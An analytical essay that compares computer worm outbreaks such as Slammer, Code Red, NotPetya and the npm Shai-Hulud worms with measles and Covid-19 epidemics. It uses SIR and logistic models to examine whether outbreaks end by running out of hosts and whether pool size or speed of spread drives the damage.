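### Famous worms and forgotten ones

Grouped by what ended their growth, the cases look like this.

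| Outbreak | Size reached | What was left of the pool | What ended growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | At least 75,000 computers | Under 10 per cent | Depletion |
| Witty (2004) | About 12,000 computers | About 10 per cent, which it never tried | Depletion |
| Code Red (July 2001) | 359,000 addresses | Disputed | Depletion and probably patching, then design (a stopping date) |
| Mirai (September 2016) | 200,000–300,000 devices | Unknown | Possibly depletion, with some devices free after restarts |
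| Mirai (November 2016) | 600,000 devices | Unknown | Probably intervention (a router patch) |
| WannaCry (2017) | At least 200,000 systems | Many vulnerable computers | Intervention that used the worm's design |
| Shai-Hulud (September 2025) | Over 500 packages | Enough for a larger second wave | Intervention |
| Shai-Hulud (November 2025) | 796 packages, over 12,000 machines | Most captured npm accounts still usable | Intervention |
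| ChainDrop (August 2026) | 400 to 1,300 packages | Unknown | Unclear |
| Tensorlake package (October 2026) | One package | Nearly all of it | Intervention |

The clear cases of depletion are all early worms that scanned at random. The SI equation assumes random scanning, which also makes a worm easy to measure with a network telescope, because telescopes record traffic sent to unused addresses. The worms with the best data are therefore the ones most likely to fit the equation. A telescope may record nothing from a worm that spreads through contact lists or package registries.

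An outbreak that infects a few hundred computers also rarely gets a detailed study, so the well-known cases are mostly ones that nobody stopped early. In the years after Mirai, a botnet called Reaper controlled 28,000 of the roughly two million devices that had the flaws it exploited, or 1.4 per cent, according to Secplicity (2018), a security company's blog. Another botnet, Hide 'n Seek, had 24,000 devices. The operators may have kept their botnets small on purpose, but neither seems to have run out of susceptible devices.

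The groups of control servers behind the Mirai worm are a less selective sample, because Antonakakis and colleagues found them by examining copies of the program, not by starting from famous attacks. They estimated each group's size from how often customers of a large American internet provider looked up the group's domains. The three largest groups peaked at about 61,000, 58,000 and 36,000 lookups in a day, and none of the other 30 reached 10,000. One group kept adding new passwords but ranked nineteenth and infected only a small share of the vulnerable devices. Most versions of Mirai were therefore minor, even though the worm as a whole was very successful. Some may have stayed small because larger groups had already infected the devices.

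A worm can also stay small even when nobody notices it. *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* (ilsoftware.it, 2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers at JFrog traced a worm spreading through npm to 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners. The worm had been active since July, and the first investigation had found only accounts controlled by the attackers. In about three months, with little to stop it, it had reached fewer victims than Code Red infected every two seconds at its peak.

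The size of the bias can't be measured because nobody has a complete list of failed worms, but its direction is fairly clear. Estimates based on well-known worms overstate the share of susceptible hosts that a typical worm infects and how often worms end by running out of hosts.

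## Have disease epidemics ended because too few people were left to infect?

Some epidemics have ended because too few people were left to infect. Measles infected nearly everyone it could reach in the Faroe Islands in 1846. In Manaus, a Brazilian city of more than two million people, Covid-19 may have infected three-quarters of the population in 2020, but new infections began to fall too early for a shortage of people to infect to be the only cause. Both epidemics are easier to assess than most computer worm outbreaks because evidence of infection remains after people recover. In the Faroes a doctor could ask villagers when they had been ill, and in Manaus researchers could test donated blood for antibodies.

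### Measles in the Faroe Islands

The Faroes, a group of islands in the North Atlantic, had 7,782 inhabitants in 1846 and had been free of measles since 1781. In late March a cabinetmaker who had visited measles patients in Copenhagen arrived and fell ill a few days later. About 6,000 people caught the disease over the next half-year, as Panum reports in *Observations Made During the Epidemic of Measles on the Faroe Islands*. Panum, a Danish doctor, spent almost five months on the islands and saw about 1,000 of the patients himself.

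The villages had so little contact with one another that Panum could trace how measles entered 52 of them. Ten men from the village of Tjörnevig caught it at a whale hunt on 4 June, and all ten had the rash on 18 June. Nearly all the other villagers developed the rash 12 to 16 days later. When he arrived on 2 July, 80 of the 100 inhabitants were ill, and only a few were left to fall ill in the next round.

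Ten cases had therefore led directly to at least 70 more. Many of the men's contacts must have been with the same people, so R0 in the village was higher than 7. If the contacts were random, R0 was about 15.

Almost 1,800 islanders escaped measles, about 1,500 of them through quarantine, by Panum's count. Fifteen villages kept the disease out by cutting off contact with infected places, and elsewhere single households shut themselves away. Others were already immune. Panum met 98 old people who had had measles in 1781, and he found no survivor of that epidemic who caught it again. Old people who had missed it in 1781 did catch it, so age gave no protection.

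The old people also remembered that isolation had worked in 1781, and they organised many of the quarantines. The islands' doctors had at first thought isolation pointless because they believed the disease travelled through the air from village to village.

Excluding the roughly 1,500 people in quarantine and the 98 known to be immune, about 6,200 people remained for measles to infect, and about 6,000 of them (97 per cent) fell ill. Measles ended in the places it entered because too few people there were left to infect. But nearly a fifth of the islands' population had still not had it, and many of these people lived together in villages with almost no immune residents, where one infected visitor could have started a new outbreak.

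Measles spread more slowly in the last villages it reached, and Panum thought the infection was losing intensity. But it had also spread slowly in Skaalevig, where the first rash appeared on 19 May, and there he described simpler causes as well: the houses stood far apart, and families told their children and servants to stay away from homes with sick people. Fewer contacts would slow an epidemic just as a weaker germ would.

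### A blood survey in Manaus

Doctors confirmed the first Covid-19 case in Manaus on 13 March 2020. The epidemic peaked in early May, then cases fell and stayed fairly low for months, even as the city relaxed its restrictions. Buss, Prete and colleagues (2020) asked whether immunity had caused the decline in *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon*. Earlier research had estimated R0 in the surrounding state at 2.5 to 3.0. If everyone mixed evenly and took no precautions, infections would start to fall once 60 to 67 per cent of people had caught the virus, and the epidemic would end with 89 to 94 per cent infected.

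Buss and colleagues tested blood donations from each month between February and October for antibodies to the virus. Adjusted for age, sex and the test's known errors, the share with antibodies was 5 per cent in April, 45 per cent in May and 53 per cent in June, before falling to 26 per cent in October.

The number of people who have ever been infected can't fall like that. Antibodies were fading until the test no longer detected them. In 88 recovered patients who gave blood twice, the antibody signal halved about every 106 days. The test had also missed some infections from the start, because people with mild or no symptoms tend to produce fewer antibodies.

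To correct for the fading, Buss and colleagues assumed that a recovered person's chance of turning negative in a given month declines exponentially with time since recovery. They chose the rate of decline that required the fewest new infections in July and August without making the total number of people ever infected fall. This gave an estimate of 66 per cent infected by July and 76 per cent by October (range 67 to 98 per cent).

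The researchers advised caution about these figures because there was no accepted way to correct for fading antibodies. Their correction assumed that few people caught the virus in July and August. If more did, antibodies must have been fading faster than the model allowed, and the true total would be higher.

Blood donors may also differ from other residents. They were all aged 16 to 69, and Buss and colleagues thought infection was probably less common among children and older people. But people with a recent diagnosis couldn't donate, so the survey would have missed some infections. A household survey in June had found antibodies in only 14 per cent of people, but it was small (250 people) and used a less sensitive test.

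The timing of the peak is stronger evidence against depletion as the only cause. The effective reproduction number fell below 1 in late April, when between 5 and 46 per cent of the population had caught the virus, less than the 60 per cent that the simple model requires. The authorities had introduced restrictions in mid- to late March, when people also began to keep their distance. Buss and colleagues concluded that these changes, together with growing immunity, probably contained the epidemic.

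### A match with the SIR model

Nguyen and colleagues used the same data to test their prediction for overshoot, the share of people infected after the peak. They estimated an R0 of 2.3 from the first weeks of the epidemic, for which the SIR model predicts an overshoot of about 29 per cent. In the corrected antibody data, about 36 per cent of people had caught the virus by the time the effective reproduction number first reached 1, and another 30 per cent caught it by mid-August.

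They call the analysis rudimentary. It assumes that the epidemic was practically unmitigated and that the antibody correction is accurate. They chose mid-August as the end of the first wave because the effective reproduction number then started to rise again.

The match is also less impressive when the totals on either side of the peak are included.

| | SIR model with R0 of 2.3 | Manaus |
|---|---|---|
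| Infected by the peak | 57% | 36% |
| Infected after the peak | 29% | 30% |
| Infected by the end of the wave | 86% | 66% |

Both of the model's totals are about 20 percentage points too high, and the errors cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. Overshoot is also easy to predict. It lies between 25 and 30 per cent for any R0 from 1.5 to 3, so a wrong estimate of R0 would have given nearly the same answer.

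After the peak, the epidemic didn't follow the model either. In an SIR epidemic with an R0 of 2.3, the effective reproduction number falls to about 0.3 by the end, because so few susceptible people are left. In Manaus it stayed close to 1 until mid-August, so infections declined slowly or held steady. This suggests that people increased their contacts as immunity grew.

### Immunity or caution?

When people change their behaviour, the effective reproduction number depends on their contacts as well as on the susceptible share:

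effective reproduction number = R0 × *c* × *S*

Here *S* is the susceptible share of the population and *c* is the current rate of risky contact as a fraction of the normal rate. Case counts can show how the product of *S* and *c* is changing, but not how much of the change comes from each.

Suppose R0 is 2.5 and the effective reproduction number is 0.8. This could be because 68 per cent of people are immune and everyone is behaving normally, or because only 20 per cent are immune and people have cut their contacts to 40 per cent of normal. Cases fall at the same rate in both epidemics. But if people in the second epidemic resume their normal contacts, each infected person will infect two others on average, while the first epidemic will continue to shrink.

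Antibody surveys can show when immunity alone doesn't explain why an epidemic stopped growing, as in São Paulo, the second city Buss and colleagues studied. R0 was similar in the two cities, but São Paulo's epidemic rose and fell more slowly, and its daily deaths were fairly stable between June and October. By October, 29 per cent of its people had caught the virus. With an R0 of 2.5 and normal contacts, that much immunity would lower the effective reproduction number only to 1.8, and deaths would have climbed steeply. People must have had far fewer risky contacts than usual, or something else about the city was slowing the virus.

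The same calculation gives a different result for Manaus, where 66 per cent of people were immune in July. At normal levels of contact, the effective reproduction number would have been between 0.8 and 1.0, depending on R0. Changes in behaviour were probably needed to stop the epidemic growing in April, but by July immunity alone could have been enough. This is consistent with cases staying low in the following months, when restrictions were looser. The conclusion depends on the antibody correction being about right.

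Elsewhere, many more factors affected epidemics. Marsh attributes changes in the growth rate of Germany's cases to public awareness, restrictions and their relaxation, holidays, the seasons, new variants and vaccination. He credits restrictions and similar measures with the decline of the first German wave, even though the wave had a peak and a long tail much like those of an epidemic that runs out of susceptible people.

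Behaviour can also produce several waves with no new susceptible people. *The Complex Interplay Between Risk Tolerance and the Spread of Infectious Diseases* adds a group of people who are susceptible but protecting themselves, for example by wearing masks or staying at home. If the protection works perfectly, the share of people in this group, *P*, changes at the rate

d*P*/d*t* = λ*SI* − δ*P*

where *S* now counts only the susceptible people who aren't protecting themselves. They start to take precautions at a rate that rises with the number of infected people, *I*, and they give them up at a constant rate, δ. As infections increase, more people protect themselves and the wave subsides. Precautions then lapse, and if some infected people remain, a second wave begins.

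These waves can't go on for ever, because each one makes more people immune. If people respond strongly enough, the model epidemic ends at the herd immunity threshold. For an R0 of 2.5, this reduces the total infected from 89 to 60 per cent. More caution doesn't lower the total further in the model, because the infection never quite disappears and returns whenever precautions lapse. In a real population, the infection could die out by chance between waves, leaving many more people uninfected.

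There is some historical evidence for waves of this kind, though it is limited. The same paper cites a 1636 plague outbreak in the London parish of St Martin in the Fields, where a smaller second wave followed the relaxation of quarantine, and research linking later waves of the 1918 influenza pandemic to the end of social distancing. For Covid-19, it is hard to separate the effect of relaxed precautions from that of new variants.

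### When some people catch it more easily

Differences in susceptibility can also make an epidemic start to decline before 60 per cent of people have caught the infection, because the most easily infected people tend to catch it first.

Suppose a disease has an R0 of 2.5 and half the population is three times as easy to infect as the other half. The epidemic stops growing once 69 per cent of the more susceptible half and 32 per cent of the others have caught the infection, or 51 per cent overall. Differences in contact have a stronger effect. If half the people have three times as many contacts as the rest, the high-contact half is more likely to catch the infection and also passes it to more people, so immunity in that half removes the most active spreaders.

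| Population with R0 of 2.5 | Infected when growth stops | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 60% | 89% |
| Half three times as easy to infect | 51% | 79% |
| Half with three times as many contacts | 46% | 74% |

The October estimate for Manaus, 76 per cent, lies between the last two final sizes. A threefold difference between two halves of a population is not extreme, so uneven contact and susceptibility could explain why the epidemic infected fewer people than the simple model predicts. People's caution could also explain it. Buss and colleagues mention both but don't say how much each contributed.

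The effect could in principle be much larger. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary between people, the share infected when growth stops is

1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + *v*²))

where *v* is the standard deviation of susceptibility divided by its mean. For an R0 of 2.5, the formula gives 60 per cent when everyone is alike and 37 per cent when *v* is 1. A *v* of about 1.8 lowers it to 20 per cent.

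Such a low threshold doesn't fit what happened in Manaus. If people had varied that much in how easily they caught the virus, even an epidemic without any precautions would have ended with only about a third of them infected. But more than half of the city's blood donors had antibodies by June 2020, even before correcting for antibodies that had faded. Unless donors were very unrepresentative, people in Manaus can't have differed that much.

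The lower threshold also lasts only while the same people remain the most exposed. Suppose shop workers have many contacts during a lockdown while office workers stay at home. The epidemic may stop growing once most shop workers are immune. When the offices reopen, office workers, few of whom are immune, start to have many contacts too, and the infection can grow again even though no one has lost immunity.

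*The Complex Interplay Between Risk Tolerance and the Spread of Infectious Diseases* notes that earlier research has generally found smaller epidemics when people differ more in age or patterns of contact. In its own model, however, greater differences in how readily people took precautions could make an epidemic either smaller or larger. If most people are slow to take precautions, a few very careful people can't make up for them.

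### The second wave in Manaus

Covid-19 hospital admissions in Manaus rose from 552 in the first 19 days of December 2020 to 3,431 in the same part of January. If three-quarters of the city had become immune, it should have been safe from another large wave. According to a University of Washington summary, the researchers who reported the surge suggested that the first wave might have been smaller than estimated, that immunity might have faded, or that a new variant might have spread more easily or escaped existing immunity.

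A new variant, later called Gamma, was spreading in Manaus. Faria, Mellan and colleagues sequenced 184 virus samples taken from patients there in November and December (*Genomics and epidemiology of the P.1 SARS-CoV-2 lineage in Manaus, Brazil*, 2021). They first found Gamma in a sample from 6 December and estimated that the variant had emerged around mid-November. Its share of the samples rose from zero to 87 per cent in about seven weeks.

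Faria and colleagues then fitted an epidemic model to these shares and to the city's deaths. Gamma was probably between 1.7 and 2.4 times as transmissible as the earlier viruses, and it probably escaped between 21 and 46 per cent of the protection given by earlier infection. These two estimates depend on each other, because a variant that escapes more immunity needs less extra transmissibility to cause the same wave. The model also allowed immunity to fade, by half within a year in the main version. They concluded that fading alone was unlikely to explain the surge.

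A rough calculation shows how the two advantages combine. Suppose that R0 for the earlier viruses was 2.5, that 76 per cent of people were immune to them and that contacts were back to normal. The effective number for those viruses would then be 0.6, and doubling transmissibility would raise it to 1.2. Now suppose a variant is no more transmissible but escapes 32 per cent of immunity, the middle of Faria and colleagues' estimates. It can infect 48 per cent of people instead of 24 per cent, which also gives 1.2. With both advantages, the effective number is 2.4, about the same as for the original virus in a city with no immunity, so past infections protected Manaus much less against the variant than against the earlier viruses.

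If the first wave infected less than 76 per cent of the city, the second is easier to explain. With half the city immune, the effective reproduction number for the old viruses would have been about 1.25 at normal contact, enough for a slow second wave without a new variant. But Gamma would still have needed some advantage, because it displaced the other viruses within weeks in the same city, under the same restrictions and behaviour.

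*Reinfection by the SARS-CoV-2 Gamma variant in blood donors in Manaus, Brazil* (Prete, Buss and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many people had caught the virus twice. The study followed 238 unvaccinated people who had given blood at least three times, including at least once in each wave. Antibodies fade after an infection, so a fall followed by a rise indicates a second one. The share of Gamma infections that were reinfections was 14 per cent if this pattern had to appear in two different tests, and 39 per cent if one test was enough.

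Most of the Gamma infections that Prete and colleagues found were in people with no sign of an earlier infection. Of the 238 donors, 115 had shown no antibodies before 2021, and 51 of those then caught Gamma. If 76 per cent of the donors had caught the virus in the first wave, only about 57 would have escaped it. Either Gamma infected nearly all of those 57, or some of the 51 were reinfections, or the first wave infected fewer than 76 per cent. Prete and colleagues acknowledge that the tests could have missed some earlier infections, so we can't tell from their data which is right.

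Two other papers give reasons to doubt the size of the first wave. *Modelling of Waning of Immunity and Reinfection Induced Antibody Boosting of SARS-CoV-2* points out that if each wave had infected 76 per cent of the city, at least 52 per cent of residents would have caught the virus twice within about a year. *Attack rate and the price of SARS-CoV-2 herd immunity in Brazil* uses deaths to estimate that 77 per cent of the city's population had caught it by 23 May 2021, after both waves. That estimate may be too high, because the deaths include critically ill patients from elsewhere in the state who were treated in Manaus hospitals.

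However, hospital admissions and deaths overstate how many infections the second wave caused relative to the first. Alexander, Dye and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection over two epidemic waves in Manaus, Brazil*, compared antibody changes in 6,734 blood donors with hospital records. They estimated that each infection led to about four times as many suspected Covid-19 admissions at the height of the second wave as in the first. The ratio of deaths to admissions was similar in both waves, so deaths per infection must have risen about as much.

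According to *Deciphering Multifactorial Correlations of COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality in the Brazilian Amazon*, deaths in Amazonas, the state around Manaus, were almost twice as high in January 2021 as in May 2020. If each infection was four times as likely to be fatal in January, there would have been about half as many infections that month. The comparison is crude because Alexander and colleagues didn't correct for fading antibodies and the deaths are for the whole state. But it suggests that the first wave could have infected well over half the population and been followed by a deadlier second wave without most people catching the virus twice.

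As in Manaus, a second peak hit the Amazonian city of Iquitos, Peru, after a survey had found antibodies in 70 per cent of people. *COVID‐19 in Latin America and the Caribbean* gives fading immunity, new variants or both as the likely cause.

### People born since the last epidemic

Measles gives long-lasting immunity, so its pool of susceptible people refills mainly through births. Panum's figures for deaths and population growth imply about 200 births a year in the Faroes. At that rate, it would take about 30 years to replace the 6,000 people who became immune in 1846. The previous epidemic had been 65 years before the 1846 one, so almost everyone except the old was susceptible.

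A small island also has too few births to keep measles going between epidemics, so the infection dies out and can return only when somebody brings it back. On 29 January 1911, a steamer with a measles case on board brought it back to Rotuma, an island near Fiji with 1,973 inhabitants. *A Recent Epidemic of Measles at Rotuma (1913)* reports that the generation then living had no knowledge of the disease there, although a chief who had since died remembered an epidemic from his boyhood. Measles killed 326 people, about one in six of the population. The toll was heaviest among young children and people in their early twenties. People over 45 suffered comparatively little, probably because many had caught measles in the earlier epidemic.

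## Does the number of vulnerable hosts or the speed of spread decide the damage?

Both affect the damage, but they don't determine it on their own. The number of vulnerable hosts limits how many an outbreak can infect. How fast the outbreak spreads, relative to the response, determines how many it infects before somebody stops it. The damage also depends on how much harm each infection does, including to people whose own computers weren't infected.

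### What the pool limits

We can write the damage from an outbreak as

damage = infected hosts × average harm per infected host + harm to everyone else

The size of the pool limits only the number of infected hosts. If a worm can infect 12,000 computers, about as many as the Witty worm could, and no infection can cost an owner more than $5,000, total losses can't exceed $60 million, however fast the worm spreads. But if one of the computers runs a container port, its owner alone could lose more than that within days.

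The number of vulnerable computers doesn't limit the harm to people other than their owners, because a few computers may serve a very large number of people. Shippers, for example, lose money while a port's computers are down.

### A race against the response

Suppose a pool has *N* hosts, one of them is infected at the start, and infected hosts stay infected. The logistic curve then gives the number infected after *t* hours:

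infected hosts = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1) × exp(−*Kt*))

Outbreak A has a pool of 1,000,000 vulnerable hosts and a *K* of 0.1 per hour. Outbreak B has a pool of only 10,000 but spreads ten times as fast, with a *K* of 1 per hour. Defenders stop each outbreak completely at some point.

| Time of the stop | Infected in A | Infected in B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2 | 390 |
| 12 hours | 3 | 9,400 |
| 24 hours | 11 | 10,000 |
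| 120 hours | 140,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 hours | 998,000 | 10,000 |

If the stop comes within about 92 hours, B infects more hosts. After that, A does.

Early in an outbreak, the number of infected hosts is about exp(*Kt*), which doesn't depend on the size of the pool. If A's pool were two million and *K* stayed the same, A would still infect 11 hosts in 24 hours. If *K* doubled instead, A would infect about 120. By 200 hours, doubling *K* adds only about 2,000 infections, while doubling the pool adds nearly a million.

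Half the pool is infected after roughly ln(*N*)/*K*, which is 138 hours for A and 9 hours for B. The number of infections depends mainly on speed if the outbreak is stopped well before that time, and mainly on the size of the pool if it is stopped well after. A larger pool gives defenders little extra time, because the time grows only with the logarithm of *N*. At the same *K*, an outbreak takes only one and a half times as long to infect half of a pool of one million hosts as half of a pool of 10,000.

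An early response can be incomplete and still work. If defenders of A's pool cut the infection rate by only 90 per cent after 24 hours, the outbreak would reach about 64 hosts by hour 200. The same cut at 24 hours would be useless against B.

Among real worms, Slammer resembled B, because sites began filtering its traffic only after it had infected nearly all the vulnerable hosts. The first waves of Shai-Hulud were closer to A, because the registry removed the infected packages while most of the accounts that could have spread the worm were still available to it.

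The example assumes that the size of the pool and the speed of the outbreak are independent. But for a worm that scans at random, a larger pool also means a higher *K*, so it increases the number of infections no matter when the outbreak is stopped.

### What Code Red cost

This is hard to test against financial losses, because estimates of what worms cost are poor. The usual figure for Code Red and its successors, which Moore and colleagues also cite, is $2.6 billion, from the research firm Computer Economics. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2001) divides it into $1.1 billion for inspecting and cleaning servers and $1.5 billion for lost productivity, on the assumption that about one million servers were infected.

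According to *Lies, damned lies and anti-virus statistics* (Leyden, 2002), Computer Economics consulted antivirus companies, governments and large businesses, estimated how many computers were infected, applied a benchmark for the cost of cleaning one computer, and added an estimate of lost working time. Critics in the antivirus industry called the result a "guesstimate". Two companies, Sophos and MessageLabs, said the firm had never asked them for infection statistics. Michael Erbschloe, its vice president of research, replied that the total for 2001 was "not an audit" but was accurate, though he declined to say how accurate.

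A total calculated this way can't show whether damage depends on the number of hosts, because the method assumes that it does. During the outbreak, the same firm had estimated the cost at just over $2 billion for 760,000 infected computers, according to IT World Canada. That is about $2,640 per computer, compared with about $2,600 in the later estimate. If the true number of infected computers was closer to the 359,000 addresses that the telescope counted on 19 July, the total at $2,600 per computer would be only about $930 million.

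(The close agreement per computer may be partly luck. Between the two estimates, the cost of cleaning a computer fell from about $1,700 to $1,100, while the lost productivity rose from about $940 to $1,500.)

The firm's other estimates have the same weakness. Computer Economics' *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* puts the economic impact of the Love Bug, an e-mail outbreak in 2000, at $8.75 billion, more than three times that of Code Red. We can't conclude from this that the Love Bug had the larger pool of vulnerable computers or did more harm to each one.

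Cost estimates for other attacks are no more reliable. Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, a report for the US Congress, call the method behind worldwide loss figures "basically anecdotal" and add that companies have strong reasons to conceal attacks. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, collected 93 estimates for 24 costly cyber events since 1998. Ten of the events had only one estimate or several identical ones, and eight of his 20 sources were popular list articles. One estimate he discusses, $8 billion for the NotPetya attack, came from an off-the-cuff remark he had made at an insurance workshop.

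### NotPetya and the harm per host

The losses from NotPetya are better documented, because listed companies had to disclose them to investors. Russian military intelligence released this worm on 27 June 2017 to disrupt organisations in Ukraine, and it reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) compiles the losses that eight of these companies reported.

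| Company | Loss | Main disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Drug manufacturing, research and sales |
| FedEx | $400 million | European deliveries |
| Maersk | $300 million | Container shipping and ports |
| Mondelez | $180 million | Food distribution |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing |
| Nuance | $92 million | Dictation and transcription for hospitals |
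| Beiersdorf | $43 million | E-mail and some sales |
| WPP | $15 million | Advertising business |

The eight losses add up to about $1.8 billion, and three companies account for three-quarters of that. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. It lost about $6,100 per machine, more than twice the figure Computer Economics used for Code Red.

Repairing computers accounted for only part of the losses. Nuance spent $24 million restoring its systems and lost $68 million in revenue. Mondelez spent $84 million on investigation and repairs, less than half its total loss. According to Crosignani and colleagues, WPP lost comparatively little because its systems were not fully integrated. The harm per host therefore depended heavily on what the computers did for the business and how long it had to manage without them.

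Share prices provide some evidence that the type of attack matters too. Cashell and colleagues summarise a study of 22 attacks between 1996 and 2002. Three days after an attack, share prices had fallen by about 1 per cent on average if the attackers had only defaced a website, but by 15 per cent if they had obtained financial data such as credit card numbers. Another study, of 66 attacks, found no significant difference between types, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

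We can't tell from the eight companies how concentrated NotPetya's damage was overall, because Crosignani and colleagues left out companies in Ukraine and Russia, government agencies, hospitals and firms without public accounts. The security company ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). If the $1.8 billion was the other 20 per cent, direct losses worldwide came to about $9 billion.

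That is close to the White House's estimate of $10 billion, which Johansmeyer considers the most credible. The match is weak evidence, because ESET's share might refer to infections rather than financial losses, and the eight companies were not the only ones hit outside Ukraine. A few firms had enormous losses, but Ukrainian organisations may have borne most of the total.

Even figures for individual companies don't match exactly. The US Justice Department put the combined losses of a FedEx subsidiary, a large American drug manufacturer and a Pennsylvania hospital group at nearly $1 billion. But FedEx and Merck, presumably the manufacturer, reported $1.07 billion between them, without the hospital group. Sources disagree more about NotPetya's rank. Crosignani and colleagues call it the most damaging cyberattack in history, while Johansmeyer's data set includes nine other events that cost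 at least as much.

### Harm outside the pool

NotPetya also harmed companies that did business with its victims. Crosignani and colleagues compared customers of the eight companies with similar firms and estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times what the eight companies lost. Patching their own computers would not have protected these customers.

The $7.3 billion figure is uncertain. The first version of the study gave $15 billion, as Roland (2020) reported in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*. The authors call the revised figure conservative, and the journal version, *Pirates without borders* (2023), keeps the fourfold ratio.

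Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the companies that supplied the eight victims, or on the customers of the victims' customers. Losses were concentrated among direct customers that had few alternative suppliers. Many customers maintained investment and employment by drawing on cash reserves and bank credit.

Profits don't measure all of the harm. Hospitals lost the use of Nuance's dictation service, and Merck could not supply vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Delays in treatment could harm patients without appearing in any company's accounts.

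Worms can also damage equipment that they can't infect. Moore and colleagues report that Code Red's requests made some routers, switches, modems and printers crash or restart. Most of Slammer's harm was of this kind, because one infected server could cut off everyone who shared its internet connection.

### When many hosts fail at once

Faster spread can increase the damage even if the number of infected hosts stays the same, because people can repair only so many computers a day. Maersk took ten days to reinstall its 49,000 machines. If staff worked at a steady rate of 4,900 a day, the average machine was out of use for five days, and the company lost 245,000 machine-days of use. If the same infections had arrived over several months, staff could have repaired most machines within a day, and the total would have been below 49,000 machine-days.

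If *n* machines fail together and staff can repair *r* a day, the last machine waits *n*/*r* days and the average one waits half as long. The total time lost is

*n* × *n*/(2*r*) = *n*²/(2*r*)

Twice as many infections cause four times as much lost time, but only when infections arrive much faster than staff can repair them. A fast worm in a large pool of vulnerable hosts therefore causes more lost time than the number of hosts alone would suggest.

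The money lost in an attack isn't proportional to the machine time lost. Maersk's staff did much of their work by hand, and the company's volume fell by only 20 per cent during the ten days. Cashell and colleagues similarly think a short-lived attack would probably have small effects on a whole economy, and that being able to restore systems quickly may be almost as important as preventing attacks.

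Hospitals have a similar limit during an epidemic. In the SIR model, raising R0 from 2 to 3 increases the share of people ever infected from 80 to 94 per cent, but doubles the largest share infected at one time, from 15 to 30 per cent. If a city of 100,000 people had 200 free hospital beds and one in every 100 infected people needed a bed, peak demand would be 150 beds at an R0 of 2 and 300 at an R0 of 3. Total infections would rise by less than a fifth, but at the peak 100 patients would have no bed.

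Some kinds of harm grow more slowly than the number of infections. Once one copy of Slammer had filled an office's internet connection, a second copy there did little further harm to the people using that connection.

### A worst-case worm

In 2004 Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had both helped to analyse Slammer, estimated what a single worm could cost the United States. They imagined the worst worm they thought plausible, one that attacked commonly used Windows services, and made a crude calculation of the damage to help people judge how much to spend on defence (Bekker, 2004, *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*).

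The estimate of $50 billion in damage makes sense only if there are many vulnerable hosts and the worm has a harmful *payload*, which is what it does to a host besides spreading. At $2,600 per computer, the figure used for Code Red, that much damage would require about 19 million infected computers. At Maersk's $6,100 per computer, it would require about 8 million.

Neither Witty nor Slammer combined a large number of hosts with a destructive payload. Witty destroyed data but infected only about 12,000 hosts, so the damage would have had to average more than $4 million per host to reach the same total. Slammer infected at least six times as many computers but carried no harmful payload. Moore, Paxson and colleagues thought its effects would probably have been far more severe if it had carried one or exploited a more widespread flaw.

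### Shrinking the pool in advance

The best argument for focusing on the number of vulnerable hosts is that reducing it before an outbreak works no matter how fast the outbreak spreads. Whether a worm scans six addresses a second or 4,000, it can't infect a computer that lacks the flaw.

In outbreak B, defenders save about 600 of the 10,000 hosts if they stop the spread after 12 hours instead of 24, but owners save 5,000 if they patch half the hosts beforehand. A faster response is much more useful against outbreak A, where stopping the spread after 100 hours instead of 200 reduces the number of infected hosts from 998,000 to about 22,000.

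Patching half of A's hosts beforehand would reduce the number infected in the first 200 hours to about 500,000 if *K* stayed the same. If A were a worm that scanned at random, the smaller pool of hosts would also halve *K*, and only about 21,000 would be infected. Patching in advance would then reduce infections as much as responding twice as fast, without anyone having to notice the outbreak in time.

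Slammer left owners no time to respond, so patching in advance was almost their only protection. The flaw was discovered in July 2002, six months before the worm appeared, and installing Microsoft's patch before the outbreak kept the worm off a server. According to Moore and colleagues, patching probably also explains why Code Red infected fewer computers when it returned in August 2001. Estimates of how much the number of vulnerable computers had fallen by then vary widely.

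Patching in advance requires time and people who will do it. Witty's victims had about a day to patch between the announcement of the flaw and the worm's arrival. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw NotPetya exploited before NotPetya appeared, but Crosignani and colleagues note that many firms reportedly put off updates for fear of disrupting their software. NotPetya could also spread from an infected unpatched computer to patched ones. A company that had patched 99 per cent of its machines could therefore still have nearly all of them at risk, so limiting the connections between machines can matter as much as patching.

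### When most hosts share one weakness

A limited pool of vulnerable hosts can still be catastrophically large, which is the most serious objection to relying on the pool to limit damage. Its size depends on how many reachable hosts have the same weakness, so widely used software can put most of a country's computers in one pool. In Ukraine, the shared weakness was a tax-reporting program that the government required businesses to use, according to Crosignani and colleagues. Attackers used it to distribute NotPetya. Although the program was not well known internationally, most companies operating in Ukraine became infected.

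A shared weakness can also give a disease a large pool of susceptible hosts. In the Faroe Islands in 1846, almost everyone under 65 lacked immunity to measles.

Using a greater variety of software divides hosts into smaller pools, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of infections over time. If 100 million computers all run the same program, and attackers exploit one flaw in it every ten years, there is one outbreak of 100 million infections per decade. If the computers are instead divided equally among ten programs, each with one exploited flaw per decade, there are ten outbreaks of 10 million, which add up to the same total.

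The single large outbreak would still do more damage if recovery were limited by how fast people could repair computers. By the formula for lost time, 100 million simultaneous failures would cause ten times as much downtime as ten separate outbreaks of 10 million, given the same number of people to repair them. The smaller pools would also slow worms that scan at random. But a single supplier could protect all 100 million computers with one patch, while ten suppliers would each have to find and fix their own flaws.

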